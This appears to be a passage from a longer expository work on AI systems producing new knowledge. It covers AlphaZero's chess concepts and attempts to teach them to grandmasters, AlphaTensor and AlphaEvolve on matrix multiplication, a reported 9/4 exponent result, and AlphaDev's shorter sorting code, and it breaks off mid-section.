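Before seeing the other results, Kramnik reached a similar conclusion by watching games between versions from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 misjudged material in complicated positions and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. Later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king. Human beginners also tend to count pieces before they learn to weigh subtler advantages.

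Agreement with Stockfish did not grow steadily for every concept. After about 100,000 training steps, one of Stockfish's material scores became harder to recover from AlphaZero's later layers. In the study's preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) identify it as the imbalance score, which accounts for the mix of pieces on each side, and link the drop to earlier observations that AlphaZero treats such imbalances differently from Stockfish. The drop alone is weak evidence of a disagreement, because the network might still use the information in earlier layers and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

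The probes detect only correlations, so a probe for king safety may be picking up something that accompanies it. They also can find only concepts that someone has already thought of and programmed. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that breaks activations into recurring patterns without a list of concepts. Some patterns corresponded to recognisable features, such as the squares that enemy pieces could reach, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

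### Five centuries of openings and four training runs

In chess notation, each square has a letter from a to h, starting on White's left, and a number from 1 to 8, starting on White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a move without one of these letters is a pawn move. For example, 1.e4 means White begins by moving a pawn to e4, and 3...a6 means Black moves a pawn to a6 on move three.

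McGrath and colleagues compared the network's probabilities for White's first move with human games going back to the fifteenth century. They measured the variety of first moves by entropy, H = −[sum over moves of p × log₂ p], where p is the probability of each move. The quantity 2^H is the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

| | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
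|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, late twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, average of three runs | 2.86 | 7.3 |

Early human players nearly always began with 1.e4, and later generations gradually added other moves. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal moves about equally likely and narrowed them down, ending with a marked preference for 1.d4. Its probabilities barely changed for the first 25,000 training steps. Over about the next 30,000, it adopted both 1.e4 and 1.d4 as good moves, and the combined probability it gave to the four most popular human replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%.

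The contrast with human history is less clear than it appears from the figures. The archive has only 135 games from before 1800, mostly by relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's history includes its time as a beginner. The random noise in its self-play games also kept some probability on inferior moves.

The Ruy Lopez opening shows how much can depend on chance. It begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, and Black's two main replies are 3...a6, which chases the bishop, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence. People long considered the Berlin slightly worse, but Kramnik then championed it at the highest level, and many experts now regard the two replies as equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random starting point.

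| Training run | Probability of 3...a6 | Probability of 3...Nf6 (Berlin defence) |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% |

Taken together, the four runs support the modern human view that neither reply is clearly better, although the second run alone might have suggested that self-play had refuted 3...a6. ChessBase concluded that there is no unique good chess player. A strong preference in one trained network can be an accident of its training, so a move that differs from human practice is not necessarily an improvement.

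Most of what McGrath and colleagues could identify in AlphaZero was already in the human record. This is partly because they looked for human concepts, but the piece values and choice of openings could have differed from human theory and did not. In a few hours of self-play, AlphaZero arrived at much of the theory that humans had developed over centuries, which makes it more likely that the theory reflects the game itself and not just tradition.

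### Searching for concepts that people do not have

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) needed a method that did not start from a list of human concepts, because they were looking for what AlphaZero knew and people did not. They call the knowledge that only machines have M − H, where M is what machines know and H is what humans know.

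Schut and colleagues began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's search produced a preferred line of play and several lines it rated clearly worse. The researchers assumed that some concept explained the preference and corresponded to a direction in the network's activations.

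They represented the direction by a list of weights v, with one weight for each activation. The score v·z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. They looked for a v with few non-zero weights that satisfied

v·z(preferred line, move t) ≥ v·z(worse line, move t) for every move t

Suppose that the network had only three activations, with these values:

| | Preferred line | Worse line |
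|---|---|---|
| After one move | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 4) |
| After two moves | (1, 6, 3) | (3, 4, 2) |

The vector (0, 1, 0) selects the second activation. It scores 5 against 3 after one move and 6 against 4 after two, so it meets the condition. The vector (0, 0, 1) fails because it scores 1 against 4 after the first move. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

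Many of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this "student" on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

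The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, although the raw positions were about equally varied. For each concept, the researchers then calculated

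novelty = (error in rebuilding v from k human directions) − (error in rebuilding v from k AlphaZero directions)

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in grandmasters' games. That doesn't quite establish that no human knows it, because people may understand an idea they rarely get to play, and the comparison depends on how AlphaZero's own network represents human games.

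### The queen move to c1

One of the positions illustrates such a concept. White's queen and rooks are well placed for an attack on Black's king at f8, and most players would continue with 37.Rxh5, capturing on the same side of the board. AlphaZero instead plays 37.Qc1, moving the queen away from the attack.

The reason is that the attack cannot break through. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) explain in their preprint that White can keep an advantage only by regrouping on the other side of the board, with the queen heading for c4, a rook for e1 and the bishop for a4. If Black replies 37...Qe5, White continues 38.Qc4 Be6 39.Nxe6+ fxe6 40.Qxc6, bringing the queen to the other side with a capture.

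AlphaZero's main line, in which Black first moves the king to g7, is slower. White brings a rook to e1 and the bishop to a4 to put pressure on c6. Pawn moves to a3 and e5 then gain time by attacking Black's rook and queen in turn. White captures on c6, giving up the bishop, and moves a knight to b3 to attack the rook on d4. AlphaZero evaluates the position as better for White.

The grandmaster who studied this position chose 37.Rxh5 and thought it was White's only way to reach equality. Strong players know every part of AlphaZero's plan, including the general idea of switching sides. The grandmaster missed that the idea applied here, where the attacking pieces looked so active. Schut and colleagues suggest that people's principles lead them to consider some plans and overlook others, while AlphaZero changes plans more readily.

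Another of their examples also combines familiar ideas in a surprising way. White moves a bishop to g5, provokes a pawn move to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3, where it could have gone at once. The detour matters because in one continuation White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved, but with the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better.

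### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts from examples. The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's strongest players. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they tried to find the best move. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, but nothing that named the concepts or explained them in words. In phase 3 they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

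| Grandmaster (anonymised) | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is weak. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on 8, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Because scores change by whole puzzles, 8 rises, 2 falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles across 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

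The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have improved because they got used to the format, or because they learned that the answer was often a quiet, counterintuitive move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think players this experienced already look for such moves. They assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with so few puzzles one phase could still have been harder by chance. A better test would have shown other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and compared the gains. The researchers did make this comparison with their student network, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is stronger for a machine than for people.

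The players' comments suggest that they learned something. For the concept behind the bishop detour, one grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in phase 1 and two out of four in phase 3. In phase 3, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned. On a different concept, which involves gaining space when behind in material, a player found the right move before the teaching and missed one afterwards.

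Human players should not always copy AlphaZero's moves. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that many other moves also held the draw while giving a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero had trained against opponents as strong as itself, so it had no reason to play for such mistakes. Some of its other moves were risky for a player who could not calculate as deeply, and studying examples does not give a person that ability.

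Examples may also be a slow way to teach. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now justify their moves in English, which could make this kind of knowledge easier to pass on. But a fluent, plausible explanation might have little to do with how the program chose the move, so a test with new puzzles would still be useful.

### Chess with different rules

Any discovery in ordinary chess has to be separated from centuries of human theory, but changing the rules removes most of that theory. Kramnik proposed several small changes, and DeepMind used AlphaZero to explore how the resulting games would play. *Assessing game balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and Kramnik, 2020) compared nine variants, including one without castling and one in which players may capture their own pieces. AlphaZero learned each variant from scratch through self-play.

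The researchers found that the relative values of the pieces changed from one variant to another, and that some variants produced fewer draws than ordinary chess. Players would normally need years of competition to learn this about a new game. This is one of the clearest cases of a machine quickly producing knowledge that hardly anyone had recorded, and people supplied only the new rules and the existing training method.

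The findings are also harder to check without a human record. Researchers could compare AlphaZero's ordinary chess with Stockfish's play and that of generations of experts, but the main evidence about a new variant comes from games between copies of AlphaZero. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones in Go shows that copies can share a serious weakness. Claims about which games end in draws describe play at AlphaZero's level and may not hold for people.

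What a network learns also depends heavily on the positions it trained on. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a different chess network that plays without search and reaches an Elo rating of 2750 in standard chess. Its play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces move as usual but their starting squares are shuffled.

### What players adopted from AlphaZero

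Players had access to AlphaZero's ideas long before anyone extracted concepts from its network. DeepMind released games and supplied analysis for the 2018 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described the program's style in their book *Game Changer* (2019). They found that it often advanced the pawns at the edges of the board, with moves such as a4 and h4. Players can copy these moves without access to the network, although knowing when they work is harder.

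Whether top players adopted such ideas is less certain. González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta examined the question in *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), but Schut and colleagues describe the work on it as preliminary. Any change is also harder to date than in Go, where professionals' decisions improved soon after the first superhuman programs appeared, because chess players had already been preparing with superhuman programs for years. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but volunteers built an open version called Leela Chess Zero, and other leading programs soon adopted neural networks too, so a player who began pushing edge pawns in 2020 could have learned to do so from any of these programs.

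A resemblance between human play and AlphaZero's does not show that one influenced the other. Kramnik was playing the Berlin defence at the top level in 2000, and two of the four AlphaZero runs later settled on it without training on any of those games. To show that players learned from AlphaZero, a study would have to find ideas that were rare in both human and computer play before AlphaZero's games were published, then track who adopted them and when.

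## Matrix multiplication: methods that need fewer multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for example to draw three-dimensional scenes or run neural networks, and mathematicians have looked for faster methods since the 1960s. The results are easier to judge than a new opening in Go or chess, because a little algebra shows whether a method always gives the right answer, and anyone can count its steps.

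The usual method of multiplying two matrices combines each row of the first, A, with each column of the second, B. For 2 by 2 matrices, the top-left entry of the product C is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, where a₁₂ is the number in row 1, column 2 of A. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the whole product takes eight. For n by n matrices the total is n³.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications. The table shows his method applied to a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

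| Strassen's product | In the example |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

Adding and subtracting these products gives the four entries of C:

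| Entry | In the example |
|---|---|
| c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ | 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19 |
| c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ | −2 + 24 = 22 |
| c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ | 35 + 8 = 43 |
| c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ | 65 − 35 − 2 + 22 = 50 |

Strassen's method saves one multiplication but takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, which is not worthwhile if the entries are single numbers. But the formulas above also work when the entries are themselves matrices. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, for example, can be divided into four 512 by 512 blocks. Adding two such blocks takes about 262,000 additions, while multiplying them in the usual way takes about 134 million multiplications. Avoiding one block multiplication therefore saves far more work than the 14 extra block additions create. This is why researchers count multiplications and largely ignore additions.

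The saving also compounds, because each of the seven block products can use Strassen's method on 256 by 256 blocks, and so on down to single numbers. After ten halvings, a 1,024 by 1,024 product takes 7¹⁰ multiplications instead of 8¹⁰. In general, if a method multiplies n by n matrices with R multiplications, using it at every level multiplies N by N matrices with about N^(log R / log n) multiplications. Two levels of Strassen's method multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, so the exponent is log 49 / log 4, or about 2.807. A method that needed only 48 would lower the exponent to 2.792.

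| Multiplications for a 4 by 4 product | Exponent | Multiplications for a 1,024 by 1,024 product |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (usual method) | 3 | 1,074 million |
| 49 (Strassen, twice) | 2.807 | 282 million |
| 48 | 2.792 | 255 million |

### AlphaTensor: the search as a game

More than 50 years after Strassen's discovery, nobody had found a method that could be nested like this and used fewer than 49 multiplications. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search into a single-player game so that AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero, could play it.

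The player works on a three-dimensional array. For 2 by 2 matrices, it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A cell contains 1 if the product of those entries of A and B is one of the terms added to get that entry of C, and 0 if it isn't. The array therefore contains eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

One multiplication in a faster method corresponds to a simple piece of the same size, which three short lists of numbers define. List u gives the weights of the entries of A in the multiplication, v gives those of the entries of B, and w gives the weight of the result in each entry of C. The value in each cell is the product of the three weights. Strassen's m₅ combines a₁₁ + a₁₂ with b₂₂, and the method subtracts the result from c₁₁ and adds it to c₁₂. So u is (1, 1, 0, 0), v is (0, 0, 0, 1) and w is (−1,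 1, 0, 0). The piece has four cells that are not zero, and only one of them is wanted:

| Cell | Value in the piece for m₅ | Value needed | Product that cancels the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₂b₂₂ in c₁₂ | +1 | 1 | None needed |
| a₁₁b₂₂ in c₁₂ | +1 | 0 | m₃ |
| a₁₁b₂₂ in c₁₁ | −1 | 0 | m₁ |
| a₁₂b₂₂ in c₁₁ | −1 | 0 | m₇ |

If a set of pieces adds up to exactly the right array, it gives a correct method for multiplying any pair of matrices, with one multiplication per piece. Finding the smallest set is extremely hard. Even for 3 by 3 matrices, where the best known method uses 23 multiplications, nobody knows whether 22 would be enough.

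The game starts with the complete array. Each move subtracts one piece, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor loses a point for every move. If it reaches the move limit first, it receives a further penalty based on what remains. The weights must come from a short list such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which avoids rounding errors. Reaching all zeros proves that the method is correct, because the pieces then add up to the original array.

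As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides a tree search and then learns from the finished games. But a position in this game usually has more than a trillion possible moves, compared with hundreds in Go, so the search considers only a sample of moves that the network proposes. Fawzi and colleagues also trained AlphaTensor on solved examples, which they produced without using any human method of multiplying matrices. Splitting an array into pieces is hard, so they worked in reverse, adding up random pieces to get an array with a known solution. Training on both these artificial examples and the real problem worked much better than training on either alone.

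AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and other human records, and beat the record for several matrix sizes. It multiplied a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80. Its best-known result was a method for 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but this works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. A term that appears twice cancels out in modulo 2 but doubles in ordinary arithmetic. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor got no lower than 49 multiplications, but it found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to reach 49. The only way known before was to use Strassen's method twice.

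Fawzi and colleagues also used AlphaTensor to search for ways to multiply a list of numbers by a skew-symmetric matrix, one that changes sign when reflected across its diagonal. They noticed a pattern in its solutions for small sizes, extended it to every size and proved that the resulting method always works.

Human-designed searches soon beat some of AlphaTensor's records. Within days of its publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced its modulo 2 record for 5 by 5 matrices from 96 multiplications to 95. They started from AlphaTensor's method and rearranged it using a much simpler search, without a neural network. For example, if a method calculates p × q for one output and p × s for another, it can instead calculate p × (q + s) and p × s, then subtract the second from the first to recover p × q. This changes the method but not the number of multiplications.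 After many such changes, two of the products sometimes become similar enough to merge, which saves a multiplication.

### AlphaEvolve: a language model that edits search programs

AlphaTensor's success didn't carry over to other problems. Davis (2025) writes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that DeepMind conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe DeepMind's next attempt, a more general system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score.

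A person first writes a program that runs, even if it works badly, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The person also writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program through the evaluator and stores it with its scores. Later prompts draw on the more promising programs, but the database also preserves variety so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

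AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a stronger one that occasionally produced better suggestions. The suggestions were often useless, but this did little harm because the evaluator rejected them. To save computing time, AlphaEvolve ran easy tests on new programs first and ran harder tests only on those that did well.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for methods, rather than writing a method directly. The researchers gave it a standard numerical search to start from, which begins with random weights in u, v and w and gradually adjusts them until the pieces nearly add up to the target array. The evaluator ran each new version from many random starting points and recorded the smallest number of pieces it reached, and how often. It also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers and accepted only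 methods that were exactly correct after rounding.

One successful line of development took 15 rounds of edits. AlphaEvolve added random noise to help the search escape from dead ends, occasionally replaced weights with random values, and added a penalty that pulled weights towards whole and half numbers. Optimisation experts already know such tricks, but AlphaEvolve found a new combination that worked on this problem by testing far more versions than a person would have the patience to try. The 4 by 4 record also depended on complex numbers, which include a multiple of the square root of −1. These did not come from AlphaEvolve, as the starting program that Novikov and colleagues print already used them.

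AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It improved the record for 14 sizes in total, including these:

| Sizes multiplied | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 and 4 by 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 2 by 4 and 4 by 5 | 33 | 32 |
| 3 by 4 and 4 by 6 | 56 | 54 |
| 3 by 4 and 4 by 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 by 5 and 5 by 6 | 93 | 90 |

AlphaEvolve matched but did not beat the records of 23 multiplications for 3 by 3 matrices and 93 for 5 by 5 matrices. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program. They also used AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems.

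### Had anyone multiplied 4 by 4 matrices in 48 before?

Novikov and colleagues call their method the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting for 56 years. "In this setting" matters, because Shmuel Winograd had published a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications in 1968, a year before Strassen's discovery. For a row (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) and a column (y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄), Winograd used the identity

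x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + x₄y₄ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) + (x₃ + y₄)(x₄ + y₃) − x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ − y₁y₂ − y₃y₄

The right-hand side has more multiplications than the left, but x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ depend only on the row, so calculating them once is enough for all four entries in that row of the answer. The products that depend only on the column can be reused in the same way. Each of the 16 entries then needs two new multiplications, and each of the four rows and four columns needs two, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

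These methods cannot be nested. Multiplying out the first bracket gives

(x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) = x₁x₂ + x₁y₁ + y₂x₂ + y₂y₁

The answer should contain x₂y₂, but the bracket produces y₂x₂. These are equal for numbers but usually differ for blocks. For example, let X have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let Y have rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Then XY has a single 1 in its top-left corner, while YX has a single 1 in its bottom-right corner. Winograd's trick therefore works only when the entries are single numbers. Strassen's formulas avoid this problem because they keep entries of A on the left and entries of B on the right. Multiplying two n by n matrices with Winograd's trick takes n³/2 + n² multiplications, which is about half the usual number for large matrices but leaves the exponent at 3.

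Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but cannot be applied recursively. Their claim is about methods that can be applied recursively. For multiplying just two 4 by 4 matrices of ordinary numbers, Waksman's method still needs fewer multiplications than theirs, at 46.

Even the narrower claim may have a precedent. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) mention, in a footnote to *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48*, an earlier announcement of a similar result, which also needed complex numbers. The exponent of 2.792 was not a record for small matrices either. In 2013, Alexey Smirnov published a method for multiplying a 3 by 3 matrix by a 3 by 6 matrix with 40 multiplications, which gives an exponent of about 2.774 when nested. AlphaEvolve's method was certainly correct, and better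 than the best method the researchers knew of for 4 by 4 matrices, but it is less certain that it was absent from the human record.

### What the 48-multiplication method is worth

Davis doubted that the result had much practical or theoretical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so for matrices of real numbers the method could take anywhere from 50 multiplications, if only one of the 48 involves complex numbers, to 144, if all of them do. Davis also pointed out that the method's exponent is far above the 2.37 of the best theoretical methods, although those are useless in practice.

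Mathematicians answered the first objection within weeks. In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which gives an equivalent version of AlphaEvolve's method that uses only ordinary fractions. This version works in any number system that allows division by 2. *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in an online catalogue of such methods, lists two later versions, one with fewer additions and the other more accurate. Computers round numbers, and fast methods tend to magnify the resulting errors. In their tests, Dumas and colleagues found their 2026 version more accurate than earlier fast methods. AlphaEvolve's evaluator scored only the number of multiplications, so it did not reward accuracy or fewer additions.

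The practical gain is still small. If additions are counted too, the catalogue's most efficient version takes about 7.4N^2.792 operations to multiply two N by N matrices, while a well-known variant of Strassen's method takes about 6N^2.807. By these figures, the new method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about a million rows. Actual running times also depend on how quickly a computer can move the numbers around.

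Davis complained more broadly that the publicity described AlphaEvolve as a tool for scientific discovery in general, although it can work only on problems where a program can score the answers. DeepMind also did not publish how many attempts, how much computing or how much human time the results took. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the system and how much from the people choosing its problems and settings.

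### The exponent: from 2.371339 to 9/4

Strassen's discovery led to two lines of research, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*. In one, researchers look for methods that help with matrices of realistic size. In the other, they study how the number of multiplications grows as the matrices grow without limit. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent of N that any method for multiplying N×N matrices can reach or approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has N² entries, and many expected it to be exactly 2.

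For about 40 years, every improvement to the upper bound on ω relied on the laser method, which Strassen introduced in the 1980s. The method starts with many copies of an array that takes little work to calculate but is not quite a matrix product. It then sets some of the variables to zero, which leaves many separate matrix products. The more matrix multiplication that remains after this step, the lower the bound. Strassen's first version gave 2.479, and Coppersmith and Winograd reached 2.376 in 1990 (*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, 2026). Later improvements were in the third and fourth decimal places.

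In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues reduced the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The modern laser method involves choosing thousands of probabilities that determine which parts of the array to keep. Mathematicians had already proved that any choice satisfying certain conditions gives a valid bound, so a computer can look for a better choice without a new proof. The 2025 record used about 25,000 adjustable numbers. Dupont and colleagues rewrote the problem to run efficiently on machine-learning chips, which let them take the calculation one level deeper, with about 7 million numbers. They also designed a new search program using techniques from neural network training.

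Without AlphaEvolve, that program lowered the bound by about 0.000097. The team then had AlphaEvolve edit the program. Each test took about five hours on one graphics chip and started from the best solution found by the program's predecessor. The edits raised the total improvement to 0.000162, so about 60% of the gain came from the human-designed program and 40% from AlphaEvolve's changes. People had also supplied all the theory. The researchers then converted the answer to exact fractions and checked every condition, rounding in the direction less favorable to their result.

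Dupont and colleagues thought that larger improvements would probably need new mathematical ideas. OpenAI's models supplied such ideas within about two months. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the models proved a bound below 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4 (2.25) on 2 October.

| Date | Upper bound on ω | Main source of the improvement |
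|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.808 | Strassen's seven products |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Human refinement of the laser method |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Human refinement, with numerical optimisation |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Human-designed optimisation, improved by AlphaEvolve |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI's models |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's models |

The new approach abandoned the laser method and started from the multiplication of polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, explains its central trick. Suppose you want to multiply four polynomials, P₁ to P₄, by the same polynomial A. You can instead multiply A by three differences, P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and P₃ − zP₄. Shifting the second result by z and the third by z², then adding all three, gives

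(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + (z²AP₃ − z³AP₄) = AP₁ − z³AP₄

The middle terms cancel. If A and the P's each have two coefficients, AP₁ occupies the first three positions and z³AP₄ the next three, so you can read off both. Subtraction then recovers AP₂ and AP₃, giving four products from three multiplications.

This alone saves nothing, because the differences are longer than the original polynomials. But with five differences instead of three, the sum has a gap of two empty positions between its ends, and OpenAI's construction uses the gap to obtain part of another product. In general, c multiplications produce c + 2 results, one of them partial. Pass repeats the trick with many variables and turns the result into a method that can be nested like Strassen's. Its exponent can come as close as desired to

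(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the whole expression approaches 9/4.

According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's proof was 13 pages long and checked in Lean, but it established the bound without giving a method for multiplying matrices. Within a month, people had supplied two. Shpilka (2026) published one on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass published another three days later. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the bound from complex numbers to other number systems and showed that the same ingredients could not give a bound below 9/4. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) gave a more direct proof in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. So mathematicians understood the result well enough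 to rebuild and extend it within weeks, although nobody can use it in practice because, as Pass notes, the method's hidden constants are enormous.

On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof, also checked in Lean, that ω is exactly 9/4, so no method can have a lower exponent. The proof shows that a faster method would let someone repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether the items in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. No one had previously proved a lower bound on the exponent above the obvious 2. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve could not have produced this result by searching for methods, because failing to find a faster method does not prove that none exists.

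The theorem leaves the best method for small matrices almost entirely open. Maier reports that OpenAI's manuscript also shows that multiplying two n by n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up. For 4 by 4 matrices that minimum is 12, far too low to settle whether any method can use fewer than 48.

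## Sorting: shorter machine code for a routine task

Computers often have to sort things, such as search results by relevance or files by date. Programmers rarely write the code for this themselves. Instead, they call a library routine that breaks a long list into shorter pieces and has special code for very short lists. In 2023, DeepMind presented AlphaDev, a system that found shorter code for sorting three numbers and for sorting five. For three numbers, it found that one of the 18 instructions was unnecessary.

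### Writing a program as a game

A processor runs simple instructions and keeps the numbers it is using in a few storage slots called registers. One kind of instruction copies a number from one place to another, a second compares two numbers, and a third, the conditional move, copies a number only if the last comparison had a certain result. Programmers usually write code in a language such as C++, and a program called a compiler translates that code into these instructions.

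*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, an adaptation of AlphaZero that writes machine instructions directly. It starts each game with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction. Its neural network receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after the program runs on test lists. The reward depends on how correct the output is and on either the program's length or its running time. The researchers ruled out many moves in advance, for example by making AlphaDev read the numbers from memory in order.

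Three numbers can come in 13 different orders, counting ties, and five can come in 541. The program only compares its inputs with one another, so if it passes a test on every possible order, that proves it will sort any numbers.

The checker had to test programs on more than lists of 0s and 1s. Those lists are enough for programs built entirely from steps that compare two numbers and swap them if necessary, but AlphaDev could separate the comparison from the moves. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. AlphaDev's best correct program for four numbers has 28 instructions, so testing only 0s and 1s could have produced a false record.

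### The unnecessary copy

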